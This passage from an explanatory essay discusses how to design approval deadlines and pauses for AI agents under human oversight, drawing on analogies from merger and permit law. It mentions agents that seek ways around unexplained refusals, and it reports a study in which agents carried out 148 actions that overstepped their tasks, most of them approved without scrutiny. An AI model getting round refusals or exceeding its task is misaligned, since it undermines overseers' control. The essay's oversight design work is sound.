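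A warning achieves nothing if nobody is there to receive it. For jobs that start on a schedule, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any request that needs a person's approval and telling the agent that nobody was present. The reason matters because an agent that is refused without one may look for a way around the refusal.

Another option is to let the action go ahead at the deadline but keep the power to undo it, as US merger law does. Between June 2021 and July 2022, the FTC sent 204 letters warning companies that its investigations remained open, equal to about 2.6 percent of 7,700 merger filings, according to PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg investigation. By April 2024, the FTC had not undone any of those mergers. Some of them may have been harmless, so this does not prove that the power was useless, but an agency too busy to investigate before a merger may be just as busy afterwards.

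The letters also left companies unsure whether their reviews had ended. Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, objected that the statutory timetable was "suffering death by a thousand cuts". Companies have a legitimate interest in knowing when a review is over, but an agent does not, so an overseer can indefinitely keep the power to undo the agent's actions.

The overseer would still have to find the actions worth undoing. Reading ten unread requests takes about as long after the fact as before and, if 5 percent are harmful, finds half a harmful action on average. Later review can at best repair harm that earlier review would have prevented. It has an advantage only when the results reveal a problem that the request did not, such as a test that suddenly fails. Expiry with the power to reverse is therefore suitable for actions that the system can undo automatically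 from a saved copy, such as edits to a file, but not for sending an email or publishing a password.

A developer could allow reversible actions in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to ask the overseer. Even for these actions, a timeout is better than advance permission only if the overseer has a real chance to object before the agent acts.

### Stopping the clock without the agent's consent

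Many of the laws in the earlier cases, including New York's permit law, the antenna rules and the French planning code, limit how an authority can stop its own clock. These limits make it more likely that an authority will decide without the information it needs, but the legislatures accepted that risk to protect applicants from the consequences of delay.

The balance is different for an AI agent, because limiting the overseer's power to stop the clock would shorten the user's wait but allow more unchecked actions. An overseer may discover at the last minute that a colleague needs to look at a request, or may suspect a problem with the agent and want to halt all its work before knowing what is wrong. Requiring a published ground, early notice or the agent's consent would prevent a sensible response in both situations. The overseer should therefore be able to stop the clock at any time, for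 any reason and for as long as necessary.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a similar approach in several companies' products, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Under that rule, an unanswered request is never approved, so an agent gains nothing from the overseer's absence.

Overseers who can stop the clock freely still need some rules, mainly to keep the record clear. The log should state who stopped the clock and when, so that nobody later mistakes a pause for a refusal. Stopping the agent should also cancel its open requests. Joshi recommends that an approval given after a stop have no effect, since the overseer may no longer know what the agent would do with it.

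Waiting for approval can sometimes be dangerous. An agent guarding a company's network may detect an intruder at night and need to disconnect a server within seconds. The company can decide in advance that the agent may disconnect that kind of server, and require approval for anything more drastic. The agent then acts on a decision that a person made, and it gains no extra authority when an overseer fails to respond.

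The case for letting overseers stop the clock freely is weaker when the delay affects people other than the agent and its overseers. If a bank's AI agent prepares loan offers and the bank's staff must approve each one, a customer may wait weeks because the staff keep pausing the reviews. The customer may well deserve a deadline, which should require the bank to give the customer an answer. Missing it could lead to compensation or a review by somebody else, but should not allow the agent to issue loans that nobody has examined.

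### Refusals that hide a shortage of reviewers

The best objection to these rules is that they let an organisation understaff its oversight. If an unanswered request fails or waits, nothing forces the organisation to notice that its overseer reads only 60 of every 100 requests. The agent cannot complain or sue, and users may assume that it is slow or incapable. The manager who saves money on reviewers never sees the resulting delays and failures. Deemed approval at least makes neglect dangerous for the organisation responsible for it.

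However, that danger would also fall on other people, because approving requests unread might delete customers' records or expose their data. It would also do little to get requests read if the overseer could refuse them all in the last minute. The organisation needs evidence of the shortage, which it can get by publishing refusal and expiry rates to its users and to whoever sets the budget for reviewers. In the example, a monthly report would show that 40 percent of requests expired without an answer.

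Refusals should be reported too, because an overseer could otherwise cut the expiry rate to zero by refusing every request unread. The report should give the share of requests refused, how long the overseer had each one open and how many refusals came just before the deadline. It should also show how often the overseer later approved the same request unchanged, which would suggest that the first refusal was not based on the request itself.

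Publication of this kind has a mixed record. When merger filings surged, the FTC (2021) began posting monthly filing figures, which showed how much work was arriving but not how many deals had passed without a full investigation. The count of 204 letters came from Bloomberg's reporting. Washington State's permit reviews apparently slowed even though the state published figures.

An overseer under pressure to improve the figures could also approve requests without reading them, and a low expiry rate would then hide the problem. In one part of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask. The agents carried out 148 actions that overstepped their tasks. Participants had approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically, so most of the failures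 would have appeared in a log as properly approved.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether the overseer catches them, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Both measures are harder to satisfy by clicking faster, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data in performance reviews.

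Somebody also has to act on the figures. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to people when staffing is tight. That may be sensible for questions about restaurant bookings, but for dangerous actions it would reduce oversight when overseers were already stretched. An organisation could instead tie the agent's workload to its overseers' capacity. If more than, say, 10 percent of requests expired in a week, the agent would get fewer tasks the next week until the organisation added reviewers or found a safe way to reduce the number of requests. A manager who wanted more work from the agent would then have to pay for more reviewers.
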